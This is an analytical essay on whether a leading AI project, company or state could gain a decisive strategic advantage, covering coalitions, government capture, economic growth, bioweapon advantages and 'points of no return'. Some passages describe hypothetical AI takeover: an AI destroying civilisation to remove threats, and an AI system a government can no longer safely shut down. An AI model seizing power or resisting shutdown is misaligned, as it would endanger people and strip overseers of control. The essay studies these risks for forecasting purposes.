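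Experts also disagree about how many surviving weapons are enough to deter an attack. Many academics think a strike that destroys 90% of an enemy's weapons is almost useless, because the remaining 10% would devastate the attacker. The US government has long aimed to limit damage, because it considers losing two cities very different from losing 20. A leader that shared this view might act on a smaller lead. Rendall and colleagues warn that fear of a first strike, even if unjustified, could make states quicker to attack in a crisis.

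### Coalitions against the leader

Assumption 5 of the argument against a runaway leader is that rivals can combine to check it. This could greatly increase the Elo lead needed to be decisive. Suppose a country's odds of winning are proportional to its strength, and that allies can add their strengths. A leader 400 points above each of ten equal rivals is ten times as strong as any one of them, but only as strong as all ten together. To have ten-to-one odds against the coalition, it would need to be 800 points above each member.

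Kokotajlo argued that a research coalition would be hard to form and would itself be a project. He also argued that the leader could keep using whatever the coalition's members published or sold. To stop this, the members would have to enforce an almost universal embargo, and a coalition powerful enough to do that could annex the leader or shut it down. A large coalition would also leak secrets to the leader more easily than the leader would leak to it. He expected two or three coalitions of nearly equal strength to form, instead of one alliance against the leader.

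Christiano questioned whether the leader would have this advantage. Companies already keep technology private and charge others to use it. A leader that refused to sell anything would have less money to buy other people's technology.

Kokotajlo's reply is strongest against a coalition that tries to overtake the leader in research, but a coalition could use threats instead. In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), other countries keep the balance of power by threatening to go to war or withhold essential parts for chip-making unless the leading country gives them access to its model weights. Countries with much weaker AI could still make such threats, but they would have less leverage over a group of governments that controlled the entire chip supply chain.

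Counting a successful coalition as a project also weakens Kokotajlo's conclusion. He noticed this, and felt it was less accurate to describe the whole world economy as one project with a decisive advantage. Outsiders could have reason to fear a broad coalition, since only a few people might control its AI, but its members would have kept any single country from dominating them.

The coalition has to form before the leader's position is secure. If it needs a year to agree on an embargo and the leader needs only four months, the coalition will be too late. This is another reason a sudden takeoff is more dangerous than a gradual one, in which states can see the leader's power growing. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that some states that fear a rival's strategic monopoly may take preventive action, so the leader could be attacked before its lead is decisive.

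### States, companies and capture

Christiano doubted that a company could pull ahead the way a major state might, partly because of the size it would need. To have more computing power than everyone else, a project would already have to account for a large share of the world's spending, and he thought at that point it would be more like a coalition of states. Kokotajlo agreed that a decisive advantage was significantly more likely if a state got involved.

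The 30-year figure comes from great powers, and a smaller organisation would need a longer lead. A project that spends $1 billion a year is about 1/100,000 the size of the world economy, so its spending would have to double about 17 times to match the world economy. Anthropic's running costs of about $34 billion a year would have to double about 12 times. Kokotajlo thought that even the small country of Estonia, as it was in 2020, could probably have taken over the world of 1920, but he was less sure about the world of 1970.

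He also objected to measuring power by income. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with less than a hundred-thousandth of the region's people and income, and ruled it three years later. Francisco Pizarro then did much the same in Peru. But Cortés had many thousands of indigenous allies, and smallpox killed much of the population he was fighting. His success is better evidence that a small group can exploit divisions among larger ones than that it can defeat them alone.

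Forethought considers a private company the least likely kind of project to become a world government. The company's own government starts with much more military and police power, can monitor the company, and can take it over by force. The company also lacks the weapons it would need to use some AI advantages. For example, an AI that was extremely good at choosing nuclear targets would help only a country with a large nuclear arsenal.

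Kokotajlo answered that a company could capture its government from within, through lobbying and activism. The company would then need a lead over the officials, voters and rival lobbyists who could stop it. That lead could be far smaller than 30 years of military progress.

A company would find it harder to capture a government that relied on several competing AI companies, because each would have a reason to expose the others. Capture would also give the company only the power the government already had. A company that controlled the United States would still face nuclear deterrence from Russia and China, so it could rule one country without a decisive advantage over the world.

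A country could also dominate economically without attacking anyone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* asks whether the leader in AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage this way. That would be more than Sytsma's "decisive economic advantage", which requires only a gap that keeps growing and gives the leader no power to command others. A commenter on Kokotajlo's *Review* suggested that a takeover would need at most half of world output, because an AI with those resources could probably win by brute force. A country with a quarter of world output would reach half in about 19 months if its economy doubled each year relative to the rest of the world's. Its rivals' nuclear weapons might still deter it from using force, so even half might not be enough.

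### An advantage in one field

A leader may not need a general lead of 30 years if it is far enough ahead in one dangerous field. Sotala's *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* makes this case for an AI with an advantage in biological warfare. He cites the security expert Bruce Schneier, who argues that attackers adopt new technology sooner than defenders and need to succeed only once. For example, if defenders have a 95% chance of stopping each attack, they have a 36% chance of stopping 20 in a row.

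The size of the lead an AI needs depends partly on its goals. An AI whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi might destroy civilisation to remove a threat. An AI whose goals include the welfare of people now alive would need a less destructive method, and probably more skill. Having to rebuild after destroying civilisation becomes less of an obstacle as companies automate more of their infrastructure.

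Sotala assumes the AI can deliver its attack widely before people respond, and he doesn't estimate how large an advantage this would require. Schneier himself thinks society still usually wins, because attackers can't do enough damage to destroy the social system. But Sotala's argument is a good reason to include biology, as well as cyberattack, among the abilities that forecasters measure separately.

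### Points of no return

Kokotajlo later shifted his attention from world domination to what he calls points of no return. *The date of AI Takeover* defines such a point as the day when people trying to reduce the risks from AI can no longer reduce them significantly. He thinks it could come years before anyone deploys a superhuman AI or the world economy doubles within a four-year period.

The leading project could cause a point of no return with a much smaller lead than it would need to conquer the world. Suppose a government hands its cyber defence to one company's AI and later discovers that it can't safely shut the system down. The company or its AI might still be unable to defeat any foreign army, but the government would have lost its best chance to regain control.

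Critics of the idea object that influence over the future usually disappears gradually, and that naming a date makes the loss look like a single event. Kokotajlo had already acknowledged that influence might not disappear in one day, but he considered the date a useful simplification for people deciding how soon their work must produce results.

There is no standard measure of how close such a point is. In the discussion of his *Review*, Kokotajlo proposed listing the skills, and combinations of skills, that could bring one about if a single group had enough of them relative to everyone else, and then finding a way to measure each. For persuasion, researchers could compare how often the leading project's unreleased model and the best model available to its opponents change officials' minds.
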